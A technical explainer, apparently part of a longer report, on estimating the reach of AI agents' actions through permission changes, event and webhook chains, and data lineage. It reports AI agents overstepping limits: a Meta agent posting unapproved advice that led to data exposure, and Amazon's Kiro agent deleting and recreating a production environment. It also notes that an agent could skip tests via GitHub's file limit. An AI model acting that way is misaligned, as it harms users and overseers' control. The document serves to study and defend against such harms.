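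SharePoint, Microsoft's system for storing and sharing documents, also passes permissions down from a site to its folders and files. But when someone shares a single document, Microsoft explains, SharePoint copies the inherited permissions to that document and stops applying later changes made to the folder or site. If 30 of the 300 files had their own permissions, sharing the folder would create 270 × 100 = 27,000 new pairs. Ticking a checkbox in the sharing window includes those 30 files and brings the total back to 30,000.

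If someone removes a group's permissions from a SharePoint library, the group also loses access to files in the library that have their own permissions. Microsoft warns that nobody can restore the group's permissions on those files, so an agent that removes a group by mistake can't fully undo this by adding the group back to the library.

Changing a group can give people access to more files than sharing a folder does. The group in the table can open 8,000 files across the company, including the 300 in the example, and none of the people gaining access could open them before.

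| Action | New pairs |
|---|---|
| Add one person to the group | 8,000 |
| Add another group of 50 people to the group | 50 × 8,000 = 400,000 |
| Move one private file into the shared folder | At least 120 |

To count what a new group member would gain access to, the estimator has to find everything the group can open, which may be in several systems. Moving a file can also change who has access to it, but this is easy to overlook because the request specifies only a new parent folder and no permissions.

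### Links

When a file is shared by link, a person may have permission to open it without knowing where it is. Microsoft describes three main types of link in Microsoft 365, its office suite, and explains when each makes a file available to search and to Copilot, its AI assistant.

| Link type | Who can open the file | When that person can find it through search or Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Whoever has the link, without signing in | After opening the link |
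| People in your organization | Any signed-in member who has the link | After opening the link, or after automatic activation |
| Specific people | Only the people and groups the sender specifies | Without opening the link first |

In a company of 5,000, an organisation-wide link could give up to 5,000 people access to each file, but nobody gains access until they receive the link. If the sender shares it through Outlook or a Teams chat, Microsoft 365 activates it automatically for up to 100 individual recipients, but not for groups. Sending the link to 60 colleagues individually therefore lets them all find the file through search immediately. If the sender uses a group of the same 60 people instead, each person can find the file through search only after opening the link.

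There is no useful upper bound on how many people could gain access through an "Anyone" link, and since they don't sign in, an administrator can't audit who they were. Microsoft's *Sharing files, folders, and list items* also describes a link for people with existing access. That link gives no one new access, so a checker that warned about every new link would raise a false alarm for it.

### Making a repository public

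This request to GitHub makes a private code repository public:

```
PATCH /repos/acme/billing
{"private": false}
```

GitHub's *Setting repository visibility* explains that when a repository is made public, everyone can read the code and fork it (make their own linked copy). The history and logs of the repository's automated tasks also become public. The change disables push rulesets, which can block unwanted uploads. On GitHub's website, a user has to type the repository's name before making the change, but the API does not require that step.

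If a developer committed a password three years ago and deleted it the next day, anyone who downloads the public repository can still recover it from the Git history. The number of new readers has no practical limit, so a useful estimate counts what they could read, such as 4,000 past versions of the code and 900 task logs. The estimate should also include a search of all that material for secrets, because a scan of the current files would miss the deleted password.

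According to GitHub's *About repository visibility changes*, a "public" repository on a company's own GitHub server is visible only to people who can reach that server. An "internal" repository gives read access to all members of the enterprise, so the estimator can count its readers.

### Computing the difference with Zanzibar and OpenFGA

Pang, Caceres and colleagues (2019), in *Zanzibar*, describe the system that stores permissions for Google Drive, YouTube and hundreds of other services. Zanzibar records each permission or relationship as a tuple of the form `object#relation@user`, where the user can also be a whole group. These three tuples describe a shared file:

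```
group:sales#member@71
folder:plans#viewer@group:sales#member
doc:q3#parent@folder:plans#...
```

Three tuples record that user 71 belongs to the sales group, that the group's members can view the `plans` folder, and that the document `q3` is in that folder. A separate rule for all documents lets anyone who can view a folder view the documents in it. Sharing the folder with the group adds only the tuple that lets the group's members view the folder.

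The estimator can use Zanzibar's Expand operation to find who can view `q3`. Expand applies the rules and returns a tree whose leaves are users or groups and whose branches show how to combine them by union, intersection or exclusion. If a leaf is a group, the estimator has to expand that group as well. Pang and colleagues report a peak of about 760,000 Expand requests per second during one week in December 2018, so this was a routine operation at Google. Zanzibar's Read operation would return no viewers for `q3`, because it returns only stored tuples and ignores the rules.

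Expand shows who has access before the change. If the rules only add groups together, the estimator can predict who will have access afterwards by adding the new group's members. This fails when a rule excludes people. Suppose documents in the `plans` folder exclude contractors, and 15 of the 100 people who would otherwise gain access are contractors. The change then creates 85 × 300 = 25,500 new person-document pairs.

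OpenFGA, an open-source system based on Zanzibar's design, can handle such rules without storing the change. Its ListUsers operation returns everyone with a given type of access to an object, including people who have it through groups. The caller can add temporary tuples that apply only to that query. An estimator can run the query for `q3` once without the proposed tuple and once with it, then compare the two lists. Repeating this for all 300 files gives the new pairs. Temporary tuples can only add relationships, so this method can't preview the removal of someone from a group. SpiceDB, a similar open-source system, has a comparable operation called LookupSubjects.

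By default, OpenFGA's ListUsers returns at most 1,000 people. If 1,500 people can already read a file, the lists from before and after the change will both be incomplete, and comparing them won't reliably show who gains access. A relationship in OpenFGA can also have a condition, a feature that *Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes is missing from Zanzibar. If a condition limits access to office hours, a query at midnight may find no new user-file pairs for a change that will expose 300 files in the morning.

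The estimator also needs recent permission data. Pang and colleagues describe a case where Alice removes Bob from a folder and then asks Charlie to put new documents there. A system that checks an old copy of the permissions could let Bob read them. To prevent this, Zanzibar issues a token called a zookie, which encodes a time. A caller can include the zookie in a request to rule out older data. If an agent later shares the folder with Bob's team, a preview that uses old data might treat Bob as an existing reader and omit him from the list of people gaining access.

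### AWS's checks for new access

AWS offers ways to check access policies before anyone applies them. One check, described in AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess*, takes an existing policy and a proposed one and returns `FAIL` if the proposed policy allows something the existing one does not. Zelkova makes the same comparison between pairs of policies. AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* lists two others, one for specific access that a policy should not grant and one for public access to a resource. According to AWS, these checks also work on Terraform plans and CloudFormation templates, so a tool can run them on changes that an agent has prepared but not yet made.

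In an example from AWS, a policy lets users start and stop virtual machines tagged with their username as the owner. The new version omits the tag condition, so the check returns `FAIL`. Suppose 50 people hold this policy and each owns 4 of the company's 200 machines. Before the change, there are 50 × 4 = 200 pairs of a person and a machine that person can control. Afterwards there are 50 × 200 = 10,000, an increase of 9,800. The check would also return `FAIL` for a change that added one pair, so the estimator has to calculate the increase from lists of users and machines.

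The check can also raise a false alarm, because it compares only two policies and may miss an organisation-wide policy that blocks the new access. A more dangerous gap is that it can't detect access gained through group membership. Adding a user to a group gives that user all of the group's permissions without changing any policy, so the check has nothing to compare.

### Potential access and likely access

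The 30,000 new person-file pairs are potential access, the most the new readers could open without a further change in permissions. Likely access is the part they will probably use. Its expected size is the sum, over all new pairs, of the chance that the person reads the file. If that chance averaged 1%, an invented figure, the expected number of pairs used would be 300. Better search could raise the average to 5% and the expected number to 1,500 without any change in permissions.

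In Google Drive, the `allowFileDiscovery` field determines whether people can find a file through search when it is open to everyone, or to everyone in an organisation, according to Google. Changing the field from false to true gives no one new access, but it makes people who already have access much more likely to find the file.

AI assistants can expose overshared files, because they search the files a user is allowed to open and include what they find in their answers. A salary spreadsheet shared too widely in 2019 may have gone unnoticed because nobody knew where it was, but an employee who asks Copilot about pay could now receive figures from it.

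There is some evidence that this happens, though most of it comes from companies that sell protection against it. ShareGate, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365, surveyed more than 850 IT and security leaders in the United States, Canada and Europe. Salivio (2026), in *UK firms face AI data exposure despite Copilot confidence*, reports that 29% said AI tools had surfaced sensitive data that the tools should not have accessed. This figure counts respondents who remember at least one such case, so it does not measure how often they occur. Another vendor, Concentric AI, found that Copilot accessed almost three million confidential records per organisation in the first half of 2025, according to TechRadar. The data came from Concentric AI's own customers, and many of these accesses may have been legitimate, since employees also ask Copilot about confidential files they need for their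 work.

The software can also change what is easy to find. From late November 2025, posts in public communities on Viva Engage, Microsoft's workplace social network, began to appear in Microsoft 365 search without any action by administrators, according to the schedule in itelio's *Viva Engage* (2025). Microsoft also describes a preview feature that lets administrators limit organisation-wide search and Copilot mainly to chosen sites, though users still get results from sites they visit often and files shared with them directly. This doesn't change users' permissions, so they can still open an omitted file through a link.

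Sensitivity labels are a less certain safeguard. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026) reports that a bug first identified on 21 January 2026 let Copilot Chat summarise emails labelled confidential, even where an organisation had rules to prevent this. Estimates of likely access depend on search and labels working as expected, so potential access is the safer figure to use for payroll files, medical records or passwords.

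### Access that cannot be counted in advance

Sharing with a group also gives access to its future members. If 30 people join the group next year, they will gain 30 × 300 = 9,000 pairs from a call an agent made long before. The estimator can report how quickly the group has grown, but it can't predict who will join.

The estimate also can't predict who will forward a link. Deleting the link cuts off everyone who used it, but any copies they downloaded remain. Similarly, making a public GitHub repository private again leaves existing public forks public. A preview for the shared folder could therefore read "30,000 new pairs now, plus future group members and any copies".

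A summary also copies part of what its sources contain. An assistant might summarise five documents that its user can read and post the summary in a channel whose members can read only two of them. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) points out that Zanzibar and similar systems do not natively cover this case, because permission to read each source does not establish who may read the combination.

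An agent can also expose data without changing a permission itself. In March 2026, an engineer at Meta asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague used an AI agent to analyse it. The agent posted a reply without approval. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, an employee then followed the agent's advice, which exposed large amounts of company data to unauthorised engineers for more than two hours. Mann reports in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* that the exposed data included user data. Neither account identifies the setting that changed. The new access came from the employee's action, so a check of the agent's own call would have found only a forum post.

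## Webhooks, deployment pipelines and event subscriptions set off by an action

In the Meta case, a person carried out the agent's advice, but in many systems, programs respond to an agent's action automatically. When an agent merges a code change, for example, separate programs not named in the request to merge it may test the new code, install it on the company's servers, and announce the release to customers.

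### Following events to their handlers

An event is a message that something has happened, such as a push of new code to the branch `main`. A handler is a program that runs in response, and a subscription specifies which events start it. Events and handlers form a graph, with an arrow from each event to the handlers that subscribe to it and from each handler to the events it can emit. Database triggers form a similar graph inside one database, but the handlers in this graph can run on another company's servers.

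To estimate what a call will set off, the estimator works through this graph:

1. Name the event the call will emit, including any details that subscriptions filter on, such as the branch and the changed files.
2. Find the subscriptions that match the event, and list their handlers.
3. Read each handler's definition and list the events it can emit.
4. Repeat from step 2 for each new event until no more appear.
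5. Mark the reach beyond any handler as unknown if its definition is not available.

Suppose an agent merges a change to an online shop's code, and the merge starts three automated workflows on GitHub. One runs tests, one updates the documentation, and one deploys the shop to four regions. Each deployment emits an event with six subscribers.

| Stage | Calculation | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow runs | 3 | 3 |
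| Deployments | 1 workflow × 4 regions | 4 |
| Event deliveries | 4 deployments × 6 subscribers | 24 |

The 24 deliveries go to six programs, four to each. A status dashboard would refresh four times, but a program that emails 5,000 customers after each deployment would send 20,000 emails. The estimate should therefore give both the number of deliveries and the number of recipients, as it does for mailing lists.

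The graph can also contain a loop, for example if a workflow runs on every push and then pushes its own change. The search can still list every affected program, but the number of runs may have no limit, so the estimator should report the loop instead of a total.

### Workflow triggers in GitHub

GitHub workflows are text files in a repository's `.github/workflows` folder, so an estimator that can read the code can usually read them too. The `on` key lists the events that start a workflow:

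```
on:
  push:
    branches: [main]
    paths: ['src/**', '!src/docs/**']
```

According to GitHub's *Triggering a workflow*, this workflow runs only if the push satisfies both the branch filter and the path filter. One matching file is enough for the path filter. A push to `main` that changes `src/cart.js` would start the workflow, but one that changes only `src/docs/help.md` would not. The order of the patterns matters because, if the exclusion came first, `src/**` would include the help page again and the second push would also start the workflow.

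On a push, GitHub uses the workflow files in the pushed code, so an agent can add a workflow and start it by merging the same change. The estimator should therefore read the workflow files as they will exist after the merge.

GitHub also ignores or shortens the path check for very large changes. If a push contains more than 1,000 commits, or if the list of changed files takes too long to generate, the workflow always runs. If the list has more than 3,000 files and the only matches come after the first 3,000, the workflow doesn't run. An estimator that applied the filter exactly would miss runs in the first two cases and predict a run that doesn't happen in the third. An agent could exceed the 3,000-file limit by reformatting a large codebase, and GitHub might then skip the tests for that change.

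A single call can emit several events. In an example from GitHub, a workflow listens for new issues and for new labels on issues. Opening one issue with two labels starts the workflow three times.

### The credential determines whether workflows start each other

GitHub gives each workflow run a temporary credential called `GITHUB_TOKEN`. To prevent endless loops, most events that a workflow causes with this token do not start further workflows. The same command can therefore have different effects:

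```
gh issue edit 57 --add-label triage
```

If a workflow runs this command with a personal access token or a GitHub App's token, every workflow that listens for labels will start, but none will if it uses `GITHUB_TOKEN`. An estimator therefore needs the token type as well as the command to predict which will happen.

The rule has exceptions. A workflow can always start another with the `workflow_dispatch` and `repository_dispatch` events. When a workflow opens or updates a pull request (a proposed change to the code), GitHub creates the resulting runs but holds them until someone with write access approves them. *Triggering a workflow* for Enterprise Server 3.20, a version of GitHub that companies run on their own machines, lists only the dispatch exceptions. An estimator written for GitHub's website could therefore predict held runs that a company's own server would not create.

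A workflow can also subscribe to another workflow by name through the `workflow_run` event. After finding the three workflows in the shop example, the estimator has to search the other files for those names. GitHub limits these chains to three levels.

### Webhooks and protected environments

A webhook is a subscription that sends each event to a web address. This command lists a repository's active webhooks and the events each one receives:

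```
gh api repos/acme/shop/hooks --paginate \
  --jq '.[] | select(.active) | {url: .config.url, events}'
```

A webhook with `*` in its list of events receives all of them. Listing a repository's webhooks requires a permission that an agent with ordinary write access may not have, so an agent that can merge code may be unable to find out who will receive the event. The list also omits organisation-wide webhooks and those that belong to installed GitHub Apps. The estimator needs separate queries for these, and usually an administrator's credential.

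A protected environment can stop a chain partway. A workflow job can name an environment, such as `production`, and an administrator can require a person's approval before any job that names it starts. In the shop example, an approval rule on `production` would hold back all four deployments and their 24 deliveries. The estimate for the merge would then be three immediate workflow runs, with the rest conditional on approval. The estimator can read these rules with `gh api repos/acme/shop/environments`.

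This protection depends on the environment name in the workflow file. If someone misspells `production`, GitHub creates a new environment under the misspelled name, with no approval rule. A job that names no environment also bypasses the rule, even if its cloud credential lets it deploy to the same servers.

### Build graphs

Workflow filters determine which automated tasks run. To find out which programs contain the changed code, an estimator can use a build graph, which records the files and libraries each program needs. Bazel, an open-source build tool from Google, can search this graph in reverse:

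```
bazel query 'rdeps(//..., //lib/currency:rates.py)'
```

The result lists everything in the repository that depends on `rates.py`, directly or through other libraries. If it listed 340 items, including 12 customer-facing services, a one-line edit to exchange rates could change all 12 services the next time someone built them.

Comparing the two graphs can reveal changes that no test will check. Suppose the billing service uses `rates.py`, but its test workflow has the path filter `billing/**`. Editing `rates.py` changes how billing works without starting the billing tests. An estimator that looked only at workflows would report billing as unaffected.

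The build graph gives an upper bound within the repository, because it includes a program even if the edit changes only a comment. By default, it also combines the dependencies for every kind of build, including those that apply only on Windows. It can still miss programs in other repositories and programs that load a file by name at runtime without declaring it as a dependency.

### Event buses and queues

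Companies often pass events between programs through a shared service. In EventBridge, AWS's event bus, a rule contains a pattern and sends each matching event to one or more targets. An estimator can list the rules with `aws events list-rules` and each rule's targets with `aws events list-targets-by-rule`. It can then test a rule's pattern against a sample event without sending the event:

```
aws events test-event-pattern \
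  --event-pattern '{"detail": {"region": ["eu-west-1"]}}' \
  --event file://deployment-finished.json
```

EventBridge returns true or false. If one of the six subscribers in the shop example had this pattern, it would receive only the event from the deployment in `eu-west-1`. The other five would still receive all four, so the total would be 5 × 4 + 1 = 21 deliveries instead of 24. The test is reliable only if the sample event resembles the real one, and a safe way to get such a sample is to copy a past event and change the fields that will differ.

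Other services distribute messages differently. SNS, another AWS service, copies each message to every subscriber whose filter matches. SQS, AWS's queue service, normally gives each message to one program, even if several are waiting. Kafka, an open-source system, stores messages and lets each group of programs read them at its own pace.

| Service | How to find the recipients | What the list can miss |
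|---|---|---|
| EventBridge | List the rules, then each rule's targets | Recipients in another account to which a rule forwards events |
| SNS | List the topic's subscriptions and read their filters | Anything that happens after delivery to an email or web address |
| SQS | List any AWS Lambda functions connected to the queue | Other programs that check the queue for messages |
| Kafka | List the consumer groups and the topics they read | Programs that read without a group, and those that start reading later |

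Permission to publish a message doesn't include permission to list its recipients. If the estimator gets an access error, it should report the number of subscribers as unknown. A message may still have consumers when SQS or Kafka returns an empty list. If the agent also changes the format of the data, the consumers of the data feed raise further problems.

### Research on chains of trigger-action rules

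The rules that people write to automate their homes and online accounts can trigger one another by accident. IFTTT ("if this, then that") lets users connect services with such rules, which it used to call recipes. Each recipe had one trigger and one action, such as posting to Twitter when a fitness tracker reaches 10,000 steps. In *Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite* (2017), Surbatovich, Aljuraidan and colleagues analysed 19,323 unique recipes that users had published.

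They labelled each trigger and action by who could observe it and who could cause it. A recipe was potentially unsafe if it could reveal information to a wider audience or let a less trusted person control something that should be more secure. By this standard, 49.9% of the recipes were potentially unsafe, or 37.0% excluding those whose safety depended on a user's settings, such as whether a folder was private.

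The researchers then looked for chains, in which one recipe's action sets off another's trigger. In one example, the first recipe saves any Facebook photo the user is tagged in to an album on the user's phone, and the second posts every new photo in that album publicly on Flickr. Anyone who can tag the user can therefore publish a photo on the user's Flickr account, although neither recipe alone allows this.

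Finding such links automatically was difficult because the services described the same event in different words. For example, the Facebook action "Create a link post" corresponded to the trigger "New link post by you". The researchers rewrote some descriptions by hand so their program could match them. They also added links through the physical world, which no API lists. For example, turning off a fan can warm a room enough to set off a temperature rule.

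Surbatovich and colleagues had no record of which recipes each person used, so they simulated users by drawing sets of recipes from the collection, 500 times for each sampling method. Sets of 20 recipes averaged 0.3 chains, sets of 30 averaged 1.2 or 1.7 depending on the sampling method, and sets of 40 averaged 2.0. The chains were almost always two recipes long.

These averages could be too high or too low. The analysis ignored the values that users choose, so it linked a heating recipe to a temperature alarm even if the heater would never reach the alarm's threshold. It also drew recipes separately, which misses the chains that people build on purpose. A company's deployment pipeline consists mostly of deliberate chains, so the IFTTT result doesn't justify stopping a search after two steps.

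A later study, *How Risky Are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?*, collected the 732 applets (the new name for recipes) that 28 people had installed, or about 26 per person, which is close to the size of the simulated sets. It found that significantly fewer applets posed realistic risks than earlier work had suggested. The sample is small, but it supports treating the 49.9% as a measure of possible problems, many of which would not harm the person using the recipe.

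Two other systems automated more of the analysis. Soteria, which Celik, McDaniel and Tan published in 2018, reads the source code of apps for SmartThings, a home automation platform. It models the states each app can put the home's devices in, then checks the model against safety rules, such as keeping the door locked when nobody is home. In a test of 65 apps against 35 rules, nine apps broke at least one rule on their own. When Soteria checked apps in combination, it found 11 further violations that had not appeared when it checked each app separately.

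iRuler, published in 2019 by Wang and colleagues, also looks for harmful interactions between rules. It uses language processing to infer which actions can set off which triggers, so it needs less of the manual matching that Surbatovich and colleagues did. The researchers simulated users' collections of rules from the installation counts of 315,393 IFTTT applets, and 66% of the collections had at least one potential problem. That figure is not a rate of chains, because iRuler also counts other interactions, such as two rules that give the same device opposite commands.

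ARGUS (Muralee et al., 2023) applies a similar method to software pipelines, following data from a GitHub event through a workflow and into the reusable components the workflow calls. In a scan of about 2.8 million workflows, it found 4,307 with serious flaws that could let an outsider run code, for example by putting a command in the title of an issue. An estimator could use the same kind of analysis to find out what a workflow will do with text an agent writes.

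Estimating the blast radius is harder when the handler is an agent. Anthropic offers a workflow component that starts Claude when someone writes `@claude` in a comment. The workflow file shows that a comment can start the agent, but the agent decides what to do after reading the comment. The estimator can only set an upper bound on the agent's effects, based on the credentials and tools the workflow gives the agent.

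### What happens behind a webhook

Most searches of this kind eventually reach a web address that belongs to someone else. The list of webhooks might contain `https://hooks.example.com/t/8841`, but the address does not show whether the program there writes a line to a log or issues refunds. GitHub's delivery log contains the request GitHub sent and the response it received, but a successful response usually confirms only that the receiver accepted the message.

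Even a readable description can omit effects. *If This Then What?* (Bastys, Balliu and Sabelfeld, 2018) showed that an attacker could write an applet on IFTTT, Zapier or Microsoft Flow that secretly sends them a user's private photos or location. An estimator that relied on the applet's stated trigger and action would leave the attacker out of the graph.

A company has more options for receivers it runs itself. It can ask each team to register the events its program emits, or trace what happened after earlier events. If a dozen previous deployments each led to an email campaign, the next one probably will too. This history can't show what happens in rare cases, such as when a deployment fails, and it goes out of date when someone changes the receiver.

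A handler can also run more than once for the same event. EventBridge retries for up to 24 hours by default if a target does not respond, and a receiver that finishes its work but replies too late may get the same event twice. The estimate for the shop should therefore be "24 events to six subscribers, possibly more than once", with a note of which subscribers are opaque.

### The outages at Amazon

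Several outages at Amazon in 2025 and 2026 led to a dispute over how far AI tools were responsible. In mid-December 2025, AWS customers lost access to Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one region in mainland China. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

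Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same result. It described the event as extremely limited, affecting one service in one of 39 regions, and said no customers had contacted it about the interruption. It also began requiring peer review for access to production systems. Jacobs reports in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* that the company said the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected.

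These accounts are largely compatible. Amazon does not deny in its reply that Kiro deleted the environment, and the permissions explain why Kiro could. An estimate based on the credential could have shown that deletion was possible, and one based on the call could have listed the services that used the environment. Neither account gives enough detail to tell whether that list would have included Cost Explorer.

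Accounts of a second outage conflict more clearly. Jacobs reports that three employees linked an earlier outage to Q Developer, another of Amazon's AI tools. The Standard places both outages in December, but GeekWire and Jacobs describe the Q Developer one only as recent. Amazon called the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in the company.

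The next dispute concerned Amazon's shopping site, which had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). One lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices. Fortune (2026) says users filed more than 22,000 reports about an outage that month. It also relays the Financial Times's account of internal documents that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed AI-assisted changes among the factors. Roytburg adds that someone removed the reference to AI from a document before managers met to discuss the outages.

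Amazon said only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said its systems had allowed the engineer's mistake "to have broader impact than it should have". It did not say which incident this was or how the mistake spread.

The two sides also differ on what changed afterwards. Roytburg cites an internal note that CNBC obtained, in which a senior vice president planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the site. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports a wider safety programme. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. Both accounts could be true if the new rules applied to every engineer.

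As in the Meta case, the AI tool only gave advice, so an estimator would have had to check the change a person made.

AWS's largest recent outage, in October 2025, had no reported connection to AI tools. It lasted 15 hours by Jacobs's account and disrupted major applications, including ChatGPT. CRN's *Amazon’s Outage Root Cause, $581M Loss Potential And ‘Apology’* attributes it to two automated systems that updated the same data at the same time, which caused a widely used database service to fail. A graph of events and handlers could have included both systems without revealing the danger, because its arrows show what can start each program but not whether two programs might write to the same data at once.

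## Data lineage: which consumers a data or schema change will break

Many programs read data on a schedule, so a change can break them hours after an agent makes it. If an agent drops the `discount` column from a shop's `orders` table in the afternoon, a sales report that reads the column may fail at midnight. A row count would show how many discounts would be lost, but not which programs use them.

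Data lineage records where data comes from and where it goes as a graph, with arrows from each source to whatever uses it, such as another table, a report or a machine-learning model. A table's consumers are everything downstream of it, and an estimator can find them with the same search it uses on any dependency graph.

### Table-level and column-level lineage

Zhang, Miao and Wang (2025), in *LINEAGEX*, define two levels of detail. Table-level lineage lists the tables that contribute to a query's output. Column-level lineage lists, for each output column, the input columns that could change its values. Some of these contribute to the value directly, while the query only refers to others, for example in a filter:

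```
SELECT order_id, price - discount AS paid
FROM orders
WHERE country = 'France';
```

The values in `paid` come from `price` and `discount`, while `country` only determines which rows appear. Dropping any of the four columns would make the query fail, so the estimator needs to track both kinds of dependency.

Suppose 14 tables lie downstream of `orders`. Five of them use its `discount` column, and the other nine use neither the column nor any of those five tables. A finance report also reads `discount`, but it builds its SQL at run time from columns a user picks in a menu. The estimator builds its graph from the files that define the tables, so the graph does not include the report. Dropping the column breaks six consumers, including the report.

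Two measures compare the predicted affected set P with the true set T:

- Precision is the share of predicted consumers that break: |P ∩ T| / |P|.
- Recall is the share of broken consumers that the estimator predicted: |P ∩ T| / |T|.

| | Table-level lineage | Column-level lineage |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted consumers | 14 | 5 |
| Predicted consumers that break | 5 | 5 |
| Precision | 5/14 = 36% | 5/5 = 100% |
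| Recall | 5/6 = 83% | 5/6 = 83% |

Column-level lineage removes nine false alarms but still misses the report. A reviewer who saw only the five correct predictions could not detect this miss, because computing recall requires a full list of what broke. A company can measure recall by dropping the column in a copy of the whole system and recording every failure.

### Three ways to build the graph

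One way to trace lineage is to parse SQL, either from the files that define tables or from a database's query log. The SQL alone can be ambiguous. If a query joins two tables and selects `name`, a parser can't determine which table the column belongs to without a list of each table's columns. DataHub's *SQL Lineage* describes how DataHub, an open-source data catalogue, looks up those lists before it maps the lineage.

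By default, DataHub reads only the last full day of query history, so a single import would miss a monthly report unless it ran that day. DataHub also omits columns that appear only in a filter. This is fine for tracing where a value came from, but risky before dropping a column. If one of the five tables used `discount` only in a filter, DataHub's method would find four of the six consumers, a recall of 67%.

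The second way is to collect events while jobs run. OpenLineage is an open standard for these events, which identify the job, the run and the datasets involved. Its *Column Lineage Facet* labels an input column `DIRECT` if the output value derives from it, and `INDIRECT` if the job uses it only for operations such as filtering or sorting. To predict the effect of dropping a column, an estimator should trace both kinds of dependency.

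When an event lists only a job's inputs and outputs, programs that read it link every input to every output. A job that copies five tables separately would then appear to have 25 connections instead of 5. OpenLineage's *Explicit Lineage* proposes letting jobs report their actual connections, which would remove the 20 false ones.

The third way is to read dependencies that developers have declared. In dbt, a tool for building tables from SQL queries, a developer refers to another table by writing `ref('orders')`. dbt's *Manifest JSON file* describes the file that stores the resulting graph, including a `child_map` with the immediate consumers of each item. This command lists `orders` and everything downstream of it:

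```
dbt ls --select orders+
```

If a developer types a table's name directly instead of using `ref`, dbt records no dependency. GoDataDriven's *Lineage* documents a check that flags any table with no declared sources, since this probably means someone hard-coded them. A table with one declared source and one hard-coded source would pass this check. Dashboards, notebooks and applications enter dbt's dependency graph as "exposures". According to dbt's *Add Exposures to your DAG*, developers can declare exposures by hand, and dbt can create them automatically for some products.

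| Source of the graph | Would it include the finance report? |
|---|---|
| SQL files that define tables | No |
| Query log | Yes, if the report ran during the period covered |
| Run-time events | Yes, if the report's program sends them |
| Declared dependencies | Only if someone declared the report or an integration detected it |

### Which changes break a consumer

An arrow in a lineage graph shows that a consumer depends on a column, but not every change to the column will break the consumer. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a review of research on software libraries, reports that actual breakage was far lower than theoretical exposure in the programming languages Java and Pharo.

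| Change to a column | Consumers that fail with an error | Consumers that run but may give wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Add | Queries in which the new name is ambiguous | Usually none |
| Rename | Those that use the old name | Usually none |
| Drop | Those that use the column | Those that find columns by position |
| Change the type | Those that cannot handle the new type | Those that now sort or compare values differently |
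| Change the meaning | None | Those that use the column or anything derived from it |

Adding a column is usually safe, but it can break a query that never uses the new column. Suppose a query joins `orders` to `customers` and selects `status` without naming its table, because only `orders` has that column. If an agent adds a `status` column to `customers`, the database will reject the query as ambiguous. Column-level lineage can't predict this, because it records no dependencies on a column that doesn't exist yet.

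Renaming or dropping a column breaks SQL that uses its name, though often not until that SQL next runs. *Not Your Usual Type(s)* (2026) gives the example of a pipeline step that drops a column a later step still uses, which causes an error at run time. PostgreSQL can protect views, which are saved queries that work like tables, but not queries stored in other programs. Its views keep working after a column is renamed, and dropping a column or table that a view uses requires `CASCADE`.

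Changing a column's type can make a query fail or silently change its results. If an agent converts a column of numbers to text, adding up the values may fail, while sorting them may put 10 before 9.

A change in what the data means is the hardest to notice. Kwok, Lin and Luo (2026), in *DataTrace*, describe a company whose exchange-rate table starts to supply the previous day's rates. The error passes through the payments and revenue tables to a dashboard, which shows revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million. Every column keeps its name and type, and no test fails. A tool could compare the new data's types, value ranges and categories with the old, but this would miss a status code that someone redefined without changing its set of values (*Metadata-Driven AI*, 2026).

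Such errors are also difficult to trace. Kwok and colleagues planted faults in realistic data systems and asked language models to find the source. Seven proprietary models identified it correctly 48% of the time on average. An agent about to change a column's meaning should therefore warn every downstream consumer, because the change will not produce an error that leads to the cause.

One update can also combine two changes. *Towards Next Generation Data Engineering Pipelines* (2025) gives the example of a column whose name and meaning change together. If a checker reports only the rename, someone might correct the name in every query, and the queries would then run without errors but still use the values as if their meaning hadn't changed.

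The affected set for the same column can vary greatly with the kind of change. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a shop wants to edit the `page` column of its `web` table, and three views lie downstream:

1. `webinfo` copies the column.
2. `webact` keeps the rows that appear in both `webinfo` and `web`.
3. `info` joins `webact` to customers and orders.

Editing a value in `page` will change only the three columns that contain the page, unless the edit creates or removes duplicate rows. `webinfo` takes its rows from `web`, so the edit changes both sides of the second view's comparison in the same way and the rows still match. OpenAI's GPT-4o found only those three columns. LINEAGEX marks 1 + 4 + 7 = 12 columns as possibly affected, because a row that stopped matching in the second view would affect every column there and in the third. Dropping `page` would make all three views unusable,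 including all 4 + 4 + 7 = 15 of their columns.

Predicting which consumers a row deletion will affect requires table-level lineage. DataHub records no column lineage for `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM customers` because the query reads no particular column, but deleting 20,000 customers would still change its result.

### Compatibility checks in schema registries

Programs that exchange messages through Kafka often register the messages' structure, or schema, in a schema registry. The registry compares each new version with earlier ones and can reject it if it is incompatible. Confluent, which sells Kafka software and services, documents two main checks. Backward compatibility means that consumers using the new schema can read messages written with the old one, while forward compatibility means that consumers still using the old schema can read messages written with the new one.

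These are the results for Avro, a common message format:

| Change to a field | Backward compatible | Forward compatible |
|---|---|---|
| Add or remove one that has a default value | Yes | Yes |
| Add one without a default | No | Yes |
| Remove one without a default | Yes | No |
| Widen its type, such as from a 32-bit to a 64-bit integer | Yes | No |
| Narrow its type | No | Yes |

When an agent changes the messages a program sends, existing consumers still have the old schema, so they can read the new messages only if the change is forward compatible. Confluent's registry checks only backward compatibility by default. An agent could remove `customer_id`, a field with no default, and pass the check, but consumers with the old schema could not read the new messages. Confluent tells users to upgrade all consumers before sending messages in the new format. An estimator has to confirm that this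 has happened, and it needs a separate list of consumers to do so.

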